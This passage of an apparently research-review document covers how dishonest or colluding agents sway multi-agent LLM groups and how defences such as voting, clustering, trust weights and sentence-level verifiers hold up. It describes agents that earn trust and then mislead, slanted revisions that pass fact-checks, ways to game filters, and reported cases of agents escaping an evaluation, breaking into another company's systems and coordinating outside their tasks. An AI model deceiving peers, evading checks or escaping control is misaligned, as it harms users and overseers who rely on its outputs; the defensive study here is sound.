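| $g(d)$ | 0.208 | 0.223 | 0.266 | 0.347 | 0.490 | 0.661 |

Next, the researchers work out how often an honest agent would meet a partner that dismisses. If $k$ of the $N$ agents are committed and the honest ones dismiss with average probability $m$, the chance is

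$$\phi = \frac{k+(N-k-1)m}{N-1}.$$

Treating the five remembered encounters as independent gives the probability of each value of $d$, and averaging $g(d)$ over those probabilities gives the honest agents' response:

$$F(m;k)=\sum_{d=0}^{5}\binom{5}{d}\phi^d(1-\phi)^{5-d}g(d).$$

The forecast is the fixed point $m^*$, where $F(m^*;k)=m^*$. At that value, the honest agents' choices reproduce the memories that led to them, so the average stops changing.

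Suppose six of the 12 agents are committed and the honest ones start with a 0.25 probability of dismissing. An honest agent then meets a dismissing partner 66% of the time, and the table implies that its own probability of dismissing rises to 0.41. At 0.41, it meets a dismissing partner 73% of the time, which raises the probability to 0.46. The increases keep shrinking, and the honest agents' average settles at 0.48.

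### How good was the forecast?

Magistrali and Shani recorded their main forecasts before running the attacks. These concerned the completed-log alert, and each outcome is an average over four runs:

| Committed agents | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.599 | 0.606 |
| 4 | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| 5 | 0.680 | 0.685 |

(These forecasts used a slightly simpler formula for $\phi$, which changes them by about 0.01 at most.)

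The researchers had decided to count an error of up to 0.05 as a success. This standard was lenient, since guessing 0.65 for all three cases would also have passed. But the errors were below 0.01, whereas predicting no change from the honest average would have missed by 0.11. The researchers had chosen their type of model after seeing attacks by one, three and six agents, so the forecasts weren't completely blind.

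The accuracy was also partly luck, because two errors mostly cancelled. With two committed agents, the honest ones dismissed more readily at a given $d$ than $g(d)$ implied, which alone would have made the forecast 0.028 too low. Assuming independent memories alone would have made it 0.020 too high. In larger groups of up to 48 agents, every forecast was still within 0.05, but the forecasts under attack were all slightly too high. For those, a straight line fitted to the same honest records did better than the measured curve.

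The forecast had a more serious weakness with the missing-line alert. Near the end of a 30-round attack by six agents, the researchers' forecast was 0.478, but the honest agents' average was 0.596. Attacks create situations that seldom appear in honest groups' records. At the forecast level, about two thirds of memories would contain four or five dismissals, but the honest records for this alert included only 108 decisions made with such memories. Forecasting would be even harder for a group that always agreed, because its records would never show how its members respond to disagreement.

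The curve is also based only on agents' choices, so it can't represent a rewrite that only slants the explanation. The Friedkin-Johnsen equation has the same limit. In a test with an explicit rule against dismissing an alert with missing records, six silent attackers left the average at 1.1%, close to its normal level. Attackers that argued raised it to 4.9%, and the forecast missed most of the increase.

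That test also suggests the large shifts depend on borderline cases, where dismissal might well be correct. It is unknown whether the method works for other models. The researchers screened four others, from the Qwen, Phi and Gemma families, but these gave nearly the same answer every time to almost all the alerts, leaving too little variation to measure a response. Because the instructions rewarded agents for matching, the results are weak evidence of how much agents would conform without that reward.

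### An average is not a takeover

Capture is a separate outcome from a shift in the average. Magistrali and Shani counted a group as captured when, at the end of each of three consecutive rounds, at least 75% of its honest agents had most recently chosen to dismiss. With one, two, three, four, five and six committed agents, respectively, 0, 0, 2, 4, 2 and 4 out of four groups were captured within 20 rounds.

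The dip at five attackers is partly due to rounding. Five attackers leave seven honest agents, and six of those (86%) have to dismiss before the group counts as captured. With four attackers, six out of eight (75%) is enough. Chance also plays a part, because in two sets of eight runs without attackers, one group met the definition of capture in one set and three did in the other. These results can't show what size of minority is critical, or whether there is a critical size. The researchers also found no useful warning sign. An alarm based on growing fluctuations preceded only one of 18 captures.

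### Showing the honest agents' reasons

Letting honest agents read each other's reasons seems a promising defence, since they could weigh those reasons against the attackers' argument. Magistrali and Shani tested this on the missing-line alert with three committed agents and eight pairs of runs. The attack raised the average probability of dismissal by 0.211 when honest agents' reasons were hidden, but the probability fell by 0.021 when the reasons were visible.

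About three quarters of that apparent contrast comes from the starting points, because dismissal was already higher with visible reasons before the attack began. Average dismissal rose from 0.255 to 0.467 with hidden reasons and fell from 0.429 to 0.408 with visible ones, so the two versions differed by only 0.06 under attack.

A later experiment separated these effects. It used the completed-log alert and six attackers, and continued each group from the same point with and without them. In a further version, random words replaced the honest reasons, to check whether extra text alone made a difference. Each row summarises six groups:

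| Honest agents' reasons | Dismissal, no attack | Dismissal, attack | Captured, no attack | Captured, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 55.9% | 69.9% | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Visible | 62.0% | 64.8% | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Random words | 37.1% | 51.0% | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Visible reasons reduced the attackers' effect from 14.0 percentage points to 2.8 but prevented no captures. The honest agents had already talked each other into dismissing the alert more often, so a small additional effect was enough to capture the group. Capture came after an average of 16.5 rounds with visible reasons and 19.7 with hidden ones. In an earlier comparison of eight runs per condition, visible reasons delayed capture, so their effect on timing is unclear.

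The random words gave the lowest rate of capture, but the attackers' effect was as large as with hidden reasons. Tests of such a defence should therefore measure where the group starts as well as how far an attack moves it. Fewer dismissals also don't mean better decisions, because the right response to this alert is debatable.

### Does the group recover?

Magistrali and Shani also replaced the six attackers with fresh honest agents after either 5 or 30 rounds of pressure on the completed-log alert. By then, the average had risen from 0.529 to about 0.70 in the 5-round case and from 0.543 to about 0.66 in the 30-round case. After 30 rounds of recovery, the averages were close to their starting levels, at 0.529 and 0.531 respectively. But only five of the eight groups in each case ended within 0.05 of their own starting level.

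The agents' short memory makes the similar recoveries less surprising. An agent has two encounters per round on average, so it replaces its five-encounter memory in two or three rounds. Thirty rounds of pressure therefore leave hardly more in memory than five rounds do. Agents that keep a full transcript, or a summary written during the attack, might recover much more slowly.

When the researchers removed the attackers without replacing them, all four captured groups left the captured state within nine rounds, but all four met the definition of capture again between rounds 48 and 56. This is only weak evidence that replacement works better, because the researchers followed these groups for longer than the others and six agents can easily reach the threshold by chance.

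Whether a group can recover depends on how steeply its members respond to each other. In the measured curve for the missing-line alert, the largest step between neighbouring values is 0.171. Five times that step, about 0.86, is an upper limit on how much members' next choices can change per unit change in the group's average. Because this limit is below 1, any disturbance shrinks each round, and the equation has only one fixed point. Agents that follow the majority of five memories have a step of 1, so the group in the earlier illustration has two stable conventions and would keep the new word after the committed agents left.

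De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, observed both outcomes. In their experiments, one agent at a time sees everyone's current opinion and states its own, without remembering earlier exchanges. If $m$ runs from −1, when everyone holds one opinion, to +1, when everyone holds the other, the chance that an agent chooses the second is

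$$P(m)=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)]+1\bigr\},$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly agents follow the majority and $h$ is the model's own leaning. A group can remain stuck against its leaning only if $\beta$ is above 1 and the leaning is weak enough.

With Gemma 3 27B, adding 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary ones changed the group's position on how to classify gender, and the group kept the new position after the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy, where the model's leaning was stronger, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect. More than 60% of the roughly 100 pairs of opinions tested with this model fell in the range where a group can get stuck, compared with 60% for the version of Gemini in the study and 30% for the version of ChatGPT.

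On the gender question, Llama 3.1 8B returned to its usual position from every starting point. Magistrali and Shani used the same model, so their groups may have recovered partly because it doesn't follow majorities very strongly. Minegishi and colleagues' larger models, which exaggerated the majority in their memory, might be harder to tip but also harder to bring back once tipped, though neither study tested this.

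Flint and colleagues calculated that an attacker can often withdraw its agents before a group has finished switching, because the remaining agents complete the change. Withdrawing too early sometimes left the group on a third word that nobody had promoted. A developer who removes the compromised agents therefore still has to check what the others are doing, and may have to restart them from a record made before the attack.

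### Agents outside these experiments

Agents also seem to converge on shared behaviour in less controlled settings. Flint and colleagues mention agents on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, that form communities around shared narratives. They also cite a case where agents meant to run in isolation found a shared channel, developed conventions within hours and agreed within days on a course of action outside their assigned tasks. Minegishi and colleagues point to the agents that coordinated with one another as they escaped an internal OpenAI cyber-evaluation and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

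None of these brief accounts explains why individual agents joined in. A few persistent agents might have persuaded the rest, but agents with similar models and tasks could also have reached the same idea independently. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need a record of what each agent had read before it joined, and a comparison with similar agents that had not read the same material.

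## Defences that limit how much any one answer counts

Slanted answers are hard to recognise, so some defences limit how much any single answer can affect the result, whatever its content. A developer can count votes before the agents talk to each other, discard answers that differ from the rest, give less weight to agents with a poor record, or hide who wrote each answer. Most of these defences rely on most answers being honest, and several also need the honest answers to be similar.

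### Voting before discussion

If agents vote before they read each other's answers, a committed agent gets one vote and can't influence the others' votes. A reviser also can't change an answer that a program has already counted. The agents lose whatever they would have learned from the discussion, but Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue in *Debate or Vote* that this is often very little. Across seven benchmarks, they found that majority voting alone accounted for most of the improvement usually credited to debate.

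They explain this with a model in which each agent holds weights on the possible answers. The agent gives an answer with a probability that depends on its weight, and adds weight to each answer it reads. In a simple version, an agent's weights add up to $A$, and it puts a share $p$ of them on the right answer. It then reads one answer from each of $n$ peers, who are also right with probability $p$, and each answer it reads gains one unit of weight. Its expected share for the right answer is now

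$$\frac{Ap + np}{A+n} = p.$$

A discussion can move an agent towards the right answer or away from it, but the average change is zero. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

The group's vote can still become less accurate. In the earlier illustration, five independent agents were each right 70% of the time, and their majority was right 83.7% of the time. If discussion brings all five to the same answer without changing their average accuracy, the final vote is right only 70% of the time, because a majority of identical answers is no more accurate than a single answer.

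A committed agent also pulls the average down. If one of the $n$ peers always gives a wrong answer, the expected share becomes

$$p\left(1-\frac{1}{A+n}\right).$$

With $A=4$ and four peers, an honest agent's expected share falls from 0.70 to 0.61 after one round and 0.56 after two.

The argument holds only if an agent's peers are as accurate as it is. A weak agent among strong ones should gain from discussion, but the strong ones lose by reading its answers. If all agents carry equal weight, the group's average stays the same. The argument also assumes that right answers are no more persuasive than wrong ones, which is more doubtful, since an agent that can follow a proof should give more weight to a sound one. When Du and colleagues tested copies of GPT-3.5 on arithmetic, the copies did much better after debating than by voting, perhaps because a reader can check each step of a sum.

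On other questions the evidence favours Choi and colleagues. In the test by Hao and colleagues, agents moved towards right answers somewhat more often than towards wrong ones, but their final vote was no better than if each had reconsidered alone. Choi and colleagues also found that debate improved when they deliberately biased agents' updates towards correction. Their result therefore applies best when agents can't tell good reasons from bad ones, which is also when a slanted answer is most dangerous.

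Voting first works only for answers that a program can count, such as "wait" and "adopt" in the example of the two text-extraction systems. If the company also wants a written explanation, an agent still has to write it and can slant it.

### Dropping answers and clustering them

Wolf and colleagues looked for defences that would also work when an aggregator reads the answers. They drew on the election of the Doge of Venice, which alternated voting with drawing lots so that no family could control the outcome. They tested four methods against their most damaging single attacker, the opposer in the second layer of a 3-3-1 system in which each agent had only part of the passage.

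In *dropout and vote*, the aggregator answers the question several times, each time reading a different selection of the second layer's answers, and the most common result becomes the final answer. Three answers allow seven selections (each one alone, each pair, and all three). The method tries every selection, so it doesn't drop answers at random.

*Dropout and cluster* starts with the same seven results. An embedding model turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the k-means algorithm uses these lists to sort the results into two groups of similar texts. The system discards the smaller group, and the aggregator writes a final answer from the larger one. Unlike a vote, this method also works for open-ended text.

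*Cluster and filter* skips the seven runs. It sorts the three second-layer answers into two groups, discards the smaller group, and gives the rest to the aggregator. *Cluster and prompt* gives the aggregator all three answers and tells it which group each belongs to.

| Defence | Accuracy | Chose the opposer's answer | Aggregator runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 50% | 1 |
| Cluster and prompt | 55% | 30% | 1 |
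| Dropout and vote | 61% | 31% | 7 |
| Dropout and cluster | 80% | 9% | 8 |
| Cluster and filter | 82% | 8% | 1 |

With no dishonest agent, accuracy was 92%. The two best methods scored too close together to rank on 500 questions, but cluster and filter needs only one aggregator run. Warning the aggregator about the outlier helped far less than removing it, at least with this 2024 aggregator (Mixtral 8x22B).

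Dropout and vote did much worse than the methods that discard a group because the opposer's text appears in four of the seven selections. With $n$ answers, any given answer appears in $2^{n-1}$ of the $2^n-1$ selections, which is always slightly more than half. Dropping answers therefore helps only when the aggregator resists the opposer in some of the selections that also contain honest answers. The number of runs also grows quickly, and ten answers would need 1,023.

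Cluster and filter came fairly close to the best possible result. Accuracy reached about 89% in the earlier test where the researchers removed the opposer's text themselves, and a filter that always deleted the right text should have matched that. If accuracy after a wrong deletion was between zero and 44%, the accuracy without any defence, the filter must have deleted the opposer's text in roughly 84% to 92% of cases.

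Both methods that discard a group brought the system's score on AlpacaEval 2.0's open-ended requests back to about 50%, roughly its level with no deceptive agent.

However, the attacker in these tests was easy to isolate. There was only one, it argued for a different answer from everyone else, and it wasn't trying to get past a filter. Two attackers that agreed would outnumber the honest agent, and the filter would delete the only honest answer. The filter also compares only second-layer answers, so attackers in the first layer could avoid it. Honest second-layer agents sometimes repeat what first-layer opposers tell them, so all three answers could look alike because they contain the same false argument.

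The filter also discards an answer when all three agents are honest but answer differently. Sorting three answers into two groups leaves the most unusual one alone, so the system drops it and loses whatever that agent had noticed.

### Choosing the most typical answer

With more agents, a system can select the answer that closely matches the most other answers. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, by Wang and colleagues, describes such a rule, SecMAS, which adapts a method for protecting machine-learning systems that many parties train together. A manager agent gives the same subtask to $m$ agents, of which at most $f$ are dishonest. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector (a list of numbers), and the system compares each pair by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

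Each answer's score is the sum of its similarities to its $m-f-2$ nearest neighbours. With ten agents ($m=10$) and at most two dishonest ones ($f=2$), that means six neighbours. The answer with the highest score becomes the group's answer, word for word. If two dishonest agents submit identical texts, each text's score still depends on its similarity to five honest answers.

The rule comes with a mathematical guarantee. It assumes that each honest answer is probably close to the correct one, so that for any small distance $\epsilon$,

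$$\Pr\bigl(\text{similarity to the correct answer} > 1-\epsilon\bigr) > 1-e^{-\epsilon^2/2\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma$ describes how widely the honest answers scatter. The chosen answer then has a similarity to the correct answer of more than

$$1-C^2\epsilon, \qquad\text{where}\qquad C = 1+2\sqrt{\frac{m-f-2}{m-2f-1}},$$

with a probability greater than $1-m\,e^{-\epsilon^2/2\sigma^2}$. The formula needs $m-2f-1$ to be positive, so honest agents must be a majority. They must also cluster around the *correct* answer, which is a stronger condition than merely agreeing with each other. If they all make the same mistake, the rule will faithfully select it.

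The guarantee is weak unless honest answers are almost identical. With ten agents and $f=2$, $C^2$ is about 10.2. If every honest answer has a similarity of at least 0.99 to the correct one, the chosen answer has a similarity of at least 0.90. If they only reach 0.90, the guaranteed minimum is about −0.02, so the chosen answer could be unrelated to the correct one. At 0.80 the minimum falls below −1, the lowest possible cosine similarity, so the guarantee rules nothing out.

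Real answers seem to vary more than the guarantee allows. In the experiments without attackers, the system's final answers had an average similarity of about 0.78 to the reference solutions. (The paper reports this as 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1.) The theorem concerns answers to subtasks, which may be closer to their references than the final answers are. But if they vary as much, the theorem doesn't explain why the rule works in practice.

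Wang and colleagues tested SecMAS on 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news, with agents running on six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. In one group of ten agents, two were dishonest. When a model summarised the group's answers, attackers that knew nothing about the rest of the system caused a wrong final answer in 61% of the news tasks. With SecMAS, no attack succeeded in more than 2% of the tasks in any field, even when the attackers knew the rule and had read the honest answers. The defence failed when the developer set $f$ to 1 but there were two attackers.

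Wang and colleagues suggest setting $f$ to $m/2-1$ if the number of attackers is unknown. This had little effect on answer quality in their tests, but it weakens the guarantee further, raising $C^2$ to 25 for ten agents.

The tests provide little evidence about slant, because the attackers' target answers were factually wrong and very different from the right ones. A slanted answer can stay close to the honest ones. Agent A's revision has the same figures, the same caveat and most of the same words as B's original, so an embedding model would probably place the two near each other. The wording that differs, "wait for a second trial" and "adopt it unless someone objects", is a small part of the text. Nobody has tested whether that difference would be enough to separate them, and the result would depend on the embedding model.

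The proof doesn't exclude this kind of attack either, because it allows the rule to select a dishonest answer that is close enough to honest ones. An attacker could aim for the middle of the group by writing a typical answer that includes everyone's main points but ends with a different recommendation. The rule might be more likely to select that answer than any honest one.

The rule also doesn't protect the text after the answers are selected. The manager agent combines the selected answers into a final solution, and Wang and colleagues assume it is honest. They also found that an attacker always succeeded when it was the only agent working on a subtask. A lone reviser is in that position, because there is no other revision to compare with its own.

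### Trust that agents have to earn

Comparing answers treats all agents alike, but a developer may know that some are more reliable. Abedini and colleagues use this knowledge to reduce the attention that honest agents give to an attacker. In the opinion model described earlier, that attention is one of the main influences on whether the attacker can take over. The system's owner asks the agents some questions with known answers and grades the answer each agent gives before reading its peers' answers. The owner then attaches a trust weight to each agent's messages. The agents are instructed to add up the weights behind each option and to follow the most trusted agents over a simple majority.

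The researchers tried three ways of setting the weights. In the warm-up version, agents first answer ten test questions, and each agent's weight is then fixed at the square of its accuracy. An agent that gets eight right has a weight of $0.8^2 = 0.64$. In the version with occasional checks, every agent starts at 0.5, and the owner adjusts the weights on a random 20% of the real questions. The combined version starts with a warm-up and continues with checks.

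The table shows how often honest agents abandoned a right answer, averaged over the three networks described earlier. An "ordinary" attacker answers wrongly from the start. A "patient" attacker knows which questions are in the warm-up, answers those correctly, and then starts to mislead.

| Attacker and defence | Ministral 3 14B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
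| Ordinary, no defence | 49% | 22% | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| Ordinary, occasional checks | 35% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Ordinary, warm-up | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Patient, warm-up | 78% | 61% | 83% | 95% | 46% |
| Patient, warm-up and checks | 36% | 8% | 35% | 15% | 17% |

The warm-up worked well against the ordinary attacker, whose constant wrong answers reduced its weight to near zero. Abedini and colleagues say that trust lowered attack success for every model, but that occasional checks made MiniMax-M2.5 slightly worse.

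Against the patient attacker, the warm-up was much worse than no defence. With GPT-OSS-120B, an attacker that had earned trust succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 9% for an ordinary attacker in a system without trust weights. Adding checks undid most of the damage, but three of the five models still did worse than with an ordinary attacker and no defence. The researchers call this a worst case, since an attacker wouldn't normally know which questions were tests.

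The failure is surprisingly large, because one trusted agent shouldn't outweigh several others. The attacker's weight is at most 1. In a group of six where everyone reads everyone, an honest agent has four honest peers. Even if each peer got only six of the ten warm-up questions right, their combined weight would be $4\times0.6^2=1.44$, so agents that added up the weights as instructed would normally have kept the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B gave in 95% of the time on average over three networks, so it must have done so at least 85% of the time in each. The agents probably followed the single most trusted peer, as if the weights were a ranking. Having a program calculate the weighted vote would avoid this problem.

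In a star network, the outer agents read only the hub's answers. If the hub is the attacker, lowering their trust in it can help only if it makes them rely more on their own first answers. The averages don't show whether that happened.

Trust weights work even less well against slanted advice than against open lies. An agent can answer every factual question correctly and still slant its advice on one purchase. Agent A, for example, would correctly answer any question about the trial's figures. Abedini and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that an attacker might target only decisions that the test questions don't cover.

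Rewriting also makes an agent's record an unreliable guide to the text under its name. If A revises B's answer under B's name, the revision gets B's weight, so readers give A's recommendation the trust that B earned. Because the owner grades B's original answers, B's weight would stay high while A kept using it. A trust system therefore needs to record who last changed each text, and should probably use the lower of the author's and the last editor's weights.

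### Hiding names

A developer could instead show agents the answers without names. This prevents an agent from gaining influence by calling itself an expert, a label that swayed even GPT-5.5 in some of Wang and Mannby's trials. Hiding names could also weaken an agent's tendency to favour its own earlier answer, which Batra and colleagues observed in small models.

That attachment is sometimes useful, however, because an agent that doesn't know which answer it wrote can't give extra weight to its own reasoning or object when someone has changed its words. Hiding names would make A's revision of B's words harder to catch, because B would see only an unsigned recommendation to adopt.

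Anonymity also leaves the text unchanged. In Hu and Qu's tests of small models, a repeated wrong answer with no named speaker persuaded the models more than the same answer attributed to six numbered people. A name can make a reader more cautious, since it marks the text as somebody's opinion.

Hiding the *number* of supporters may help more, since the GPT-4o agents that Hao and colleagues tested largely followed the majority. A program could merge matching answers and show each position once, so that agents would have to compare the reasons. This would reduce pressure from the majority but give the minority extra influence, because a single slanted answer would look as well supported as four honest ones.

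A system can hide who wrote each answer from the agents and still weight their votes by trust. It can keep a private record of authorship, use it to calculate the weighted vote, and show the agents only unsigned texts. An attacker would still benefit from a good track record, but only through the weight of its vote.

### When the minority is right

The main objection to these defences is that they can't tell an attacker from an honest agent that has noticed something the others missed. Suppose ten agents advise a town on repairing a bridge, and only one has opened the inspection report that mentions corrosion. Its answer will differ from the other nine. A vote will defeat it, a clustering filter will delete it, and SecMAS will give it a low score because it has no close neighbours.

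Correct agents could be outvoted fairly often. In the illustration with five honest agents, each right 70% of the time, this happens to at least one agent on 16% of questions. Any method that always follows the majority gets those questions wrong.

The experiments above could hardly have detected this harm, because in all three the honest majority was right almost by design. Wolf and colleagues gave every honest agent the correct answer in the multiple-choice tests. Abedini and colleagues counted only questions that all the honest agents got right when no attacker was present. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the system with SecMAS made no errors without an attack. A defence that deletes unusual answers will look nearly harmless under these conditions. To measure the harm, researchers would have to test the defence on questions where honest agents disagree and the minority is sometimes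 right.

Trust weights can protect some correct minorities, because an agent with a very good record can outweigh several mediocre ones. For independent votes between two options, the best weight for an agent that is right with probability $p$ is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

An agent that is right 95% of the time then has a weight of 2.94, and three agents that are each right 65% of the time have a combined weight of 1.86, so the lone agent's answer should win. Abedini and colleagues used squared accuracies as weights, and with those the lone agent would lose, 0.90 to 1.27. Neither formula gives extra weight to an agent of ordinary accuracy that happens to have opened the right document.

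### When to overturn a majority

A more selective defence would normally follow the majority but overturn it when some signal suggests that the minority is right. The signal might be a better argument, a source that the others hadn't read, or an agent's record on similar questions. How reliable the signal has to be depends on how often the minority is right in general.

With the same five agents and two options, the majority is right on 67% of all questions despite some dissent, and wrong on 16% despite some dissent. If the system overturns a share $t$ of the wrong majorities and a share $s$ of the right ones, its accuracy changes by

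$$0.161\,t - 0.669\,s.$$

It gains only if $t$ is more than 4.2 times $s$. A signal that caught half of the wrong majorities but overturned an eighth of the right ones would make the group slightly less accurate.

The strength of evidence needed to overturn a majority also depends on how the agents split. If three agents disagree with two, the majority is 2.3 times as likely to be right as the minority, and if four disagree with one, it is 12.7 times as likely. A lone dissenter therefore needs very strong evidence, at least when the other four reached their answers independently. If those four run on the same model or have read the same slanted summary, their agreement is much weaker evidence, and the dissenter needs less to overturn it.

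*A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a rule, developed in research on people, that can find the correct answer even when only a minority gives it. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the rule chooses the answer that is more common than people predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know that it isn't also tend to know that the mistake is common, so they expect to be outnumbered. "No" then gets more votes than predicted, so the rule chooses it even if most people said yes.

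This answers the objection when everyone is honest, but a committed agent could exploit it easily. Suppose eight of ten agents correctly recommend waiting, and each predicts that 20% of the group will say "adopt". The other two are committed agents who say "adopt" and claim to expect no support for it. The average prediction for "adopt" is then 16%, and because the actual share is higher, at 20%, the rule overturns the correct majority. To prevent this, the honest agents would have to predict at least 25% support for a position that none of them holds.

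Other signals have similar weaknesses. A committed agent can sound more confident than an honest dissenter, and a patient one can build a better record. A document is harder to fake if the other agents can open the original, although several strong models accepted forged records in Wang and Mannby's tests. In the bridge example, the lone agent has the best chance if it cites the page of the inspection report that mentions corrosion and the system has another agent read that page before discarding the answer.

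## Defences that check the text and preserve the original answers

Limiting how much each answer counts does little good if a reviser has already changed the answer's conclusion. Catching such a change requires examining the text. A slanted revision can pass a fact-check, so other defences repair individual sentences, reduce each answer to a simpler form, or keep the original for readers to compare with the revision.

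### What a fact check misses

Automated fact checkers usually split a text into separate claims and compare each one with the evidence. If a company ran one on Agent A's revision of the advice about text-extraction systems, using the trial records, the results would look like this:

| Part of A's revision | Result |
|---|---|
| The old system failed on 12 of 200 pages | True |
| The new system failed on 6 of 200 pages | True |
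| The new system halved failures | True of the trial |
| It costs 10% more | True |
| The gap may be due to chance | True |
| Adopt it unless someone objects | Not a factual claim |

The revision scores five out of five. The line that reverses B's advice doesn't count because it is a recommendation, and the caveat is still true after being moved to the end.

A stricter checker could also look for each of B's claims in the revision. It would find all the figures and the caveat, but unless its developer had configured it to treat advice as a claim, it would not detect that "Wait for a second trial" was missing.

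*What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) notes that most fact-checking research concentrates on factual correctness. It studies news previews that are accurate but mislead readers by omission. A's revision would be hard to catch even for a checker that looked for missing facts, because it omits only B's recommendation.

### Comparing the revision with the original

A better check would compare the two texts point by point. The table below is an illustration, not the output of a tested system:

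| | B's original | A's revision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Wait | Adopt the new system | Reversed |
| If nobody acts | The company keeps the old system | The company buys the new one | Reversed |
| Confidence | The gap may be due to chance, so B advises waiting | The gap may be due to chance, mentioned after the advice | Same caveat, but it no longer supports the advice |
| Conditions | Run a second trial first | Nobody objects | Replaced |
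| Figures | 12 and 6 failures in 200 pages, 10% higher cost | The same, plus "halved" | Kept, with a relative comparison added |

The rows are separate because a single similarity score would mix the reversed conclusion with everything that stayed the same. They let a developer set a simple rule, such as holding back any revision that changes the conclusion or the conditions unless the reviser explains why under its own name.

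This comparison would miss a milder slant. If A had kept "wait" but opened with "halved failures", the conclusion, default and conditions would all match. It could also delay honest work. A 20-word summary that kept B's advice but had no room for the caveat would differ in the confidence row, and the developer would have to decide whether to block the summary or just add a note to it.

The comparison also depends on who fills in the table. A language model that extracts B's conclusion can make the same mistakes as any other summariser, because it is restating B's answer. It would be safer for B to fill in its own entries when it first writes the answer, and for a program to copy them into every later version. A could then edit the paragraph but not B's entry, "wait". An aggregator that saw "wait" above a paragraph recommending adoption would have good reason to open the original.

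### Repairing one sentence at a time

Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, tested a defence called STAR, which corrects agents' messages during a discussion. After each round, a language model acting as a verifier reads each message sentence by sentence, marks each sentence as factually correct or incorrect, and gives its confidence between 0 and 1. For each sentence it marks incorrect, it also identifies the misleading claim and writes a correction.

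The system then gives each agent a suspicion score. If $\rho_m$ is the verifier's confidence in its judgement of sentence $m$, the score is

$$\Omega = \sum_{m\,:\,\text{marked incorrect}} \rho_m.$$

If the score is above 0.3, the system adds the corrections to the agent's message before the next round and excludes the agent from the final vote. A single sentence is enough to trigger both steps if the verifier is reasonably confident that the sentence is wrong.

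In the main tests, five agents discussed multiple-choice questions for three rounds, and two of them promoted the same wrong answer. In the harder version, the two cooperated. Each read the other's latest message, then either supported its argument or, if the argument seemed weak, tried a new one. The table averages the results over three sets of questions and three models (Qwen-Plus, GPT-5-Nano and GPT-3.5-Turbo), of which the last is several years old:

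| Defence against cooperating attackers | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| None | 30.3% |
| Exclude suspicious agents from the vote | 42.5% |
| Correct their messages | 62.7% |
| Do both | 69.6% |

Most of the benefit came from the corrections, presumably because they reached the honest agents before those agents changed their answers. The full defence roughly doubled the amount of text the models processed.

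STAR beat four other defences in 15 of the 18 combinations of attack, model and question set. In the other three, all involving logic questions, a method that isolates suspicious agents did better. This may be because the mistake in a bad logical argument, as in a slanted answer, often lies in the step from one sentence to the next, while each sentence may be fine by itself.

In one example from the study, the question was why a heavy metal band needed electricity at a stadium. The right answer was "concert", but a dishonest agent argued for "building". Its first two sentences said that the building needed power for lighting and sound, and that it couldn't support a modern concert without electricity. The verifier accepted both, with confidences of 0.95 and 0.90. It objected only to the third sentence, which concluded that the building's reliance on electricity was the fundamental reason,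 with a confidence of 0.40. If the agent had stopped after two sentences and let readers draw the conclusion, its suspicion score would have been zero.

A's revision would be even harder for this verifier to catch. The verifier judges sentences from its own knowledge and has no access to documents such as the trial records. It is also instructed not to mark a sentence wrong merely because it refers to another agent's response that the verifier can't see. This instruction is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but the verifier would probably let "B recommends adoption" through.

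### Can the repairer add a slant?

An agent that corrects other agents' messages can slant them, like any other reviser. In the stadium example, the verifier removed an error but also argued for the right answer, by stating that the fundamental reason was the band's need to power its instruments, amplifiers, lighting and sound for the concert. If the verifier had been mistaken, it would have put an argument for a wrong answer into another agent's message.

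A dishonest verifier could do far more damage than an ordinary dishonest agent. Luo and colleagues let the system flag up to three agents per round. If the verifier flagged the three honest ones, it could rewrite all their messages and leave only the two attackers to vote. They tested neither this nor whether an honest verifier's corrections favour its own preferred answer. They report that the verifier caught more than 70% of the dishonest agents in every setting, but not how many honest agents it flagged.

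Slanted corrections are easier to notice in this design because the corrected message includes an explanation of what was wrong, so the other agents know that someone has intervened. Keeping the original sentence next to each correction would let them judge whether the intervention was fair.

### Detecting commands and counting stances

Another defence removes as much of the original wording as possible before a model combines the answers. Gudiño and colleagues used a three-stage version to protect the consensus statements they had attacked by overwriting one participant's opinion.

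First, a detector checks each text separately for attempts to direct the model, and the system replaces each flagged text with a note that it deleted an opinion. The detector flagged 99.31% of 10,926 injected texts and none of 753 honest opinions, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below about 0.4%, at least for opinions like these.

The detector's instructions allow emotional language, strong political opinions and even non-factual reasoning, as long as the text doesn't try to override the model's task. That is appropriate for a public discussion, where participants are supposed to argue for their views, but a slanted argument that contains no instructions to the model should also pass. The 99.31% therefore measures how well the detector finds injections, not framing.

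In the second stage, a classifier labels each remaining opinion as for the policy, against it or ambiguous. A small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, condenses the participant's reasons into bullet points. The model that writes the consensus statement receives only the labels and bullet points, so an attacker's exact wording no longer reaches it.

This stage could help with slant by removing persuasive phrasing and the writer's ordering of the facts. However, one model restates everyone's reasons, and the researchers acknowledge that it may lose nuance, invent reasons or introduce subtle framing of its own. The stage also has to come before any reviser changes the answers. If the system applied it to A's revision, it would faithfully record B's stance as "adopt".

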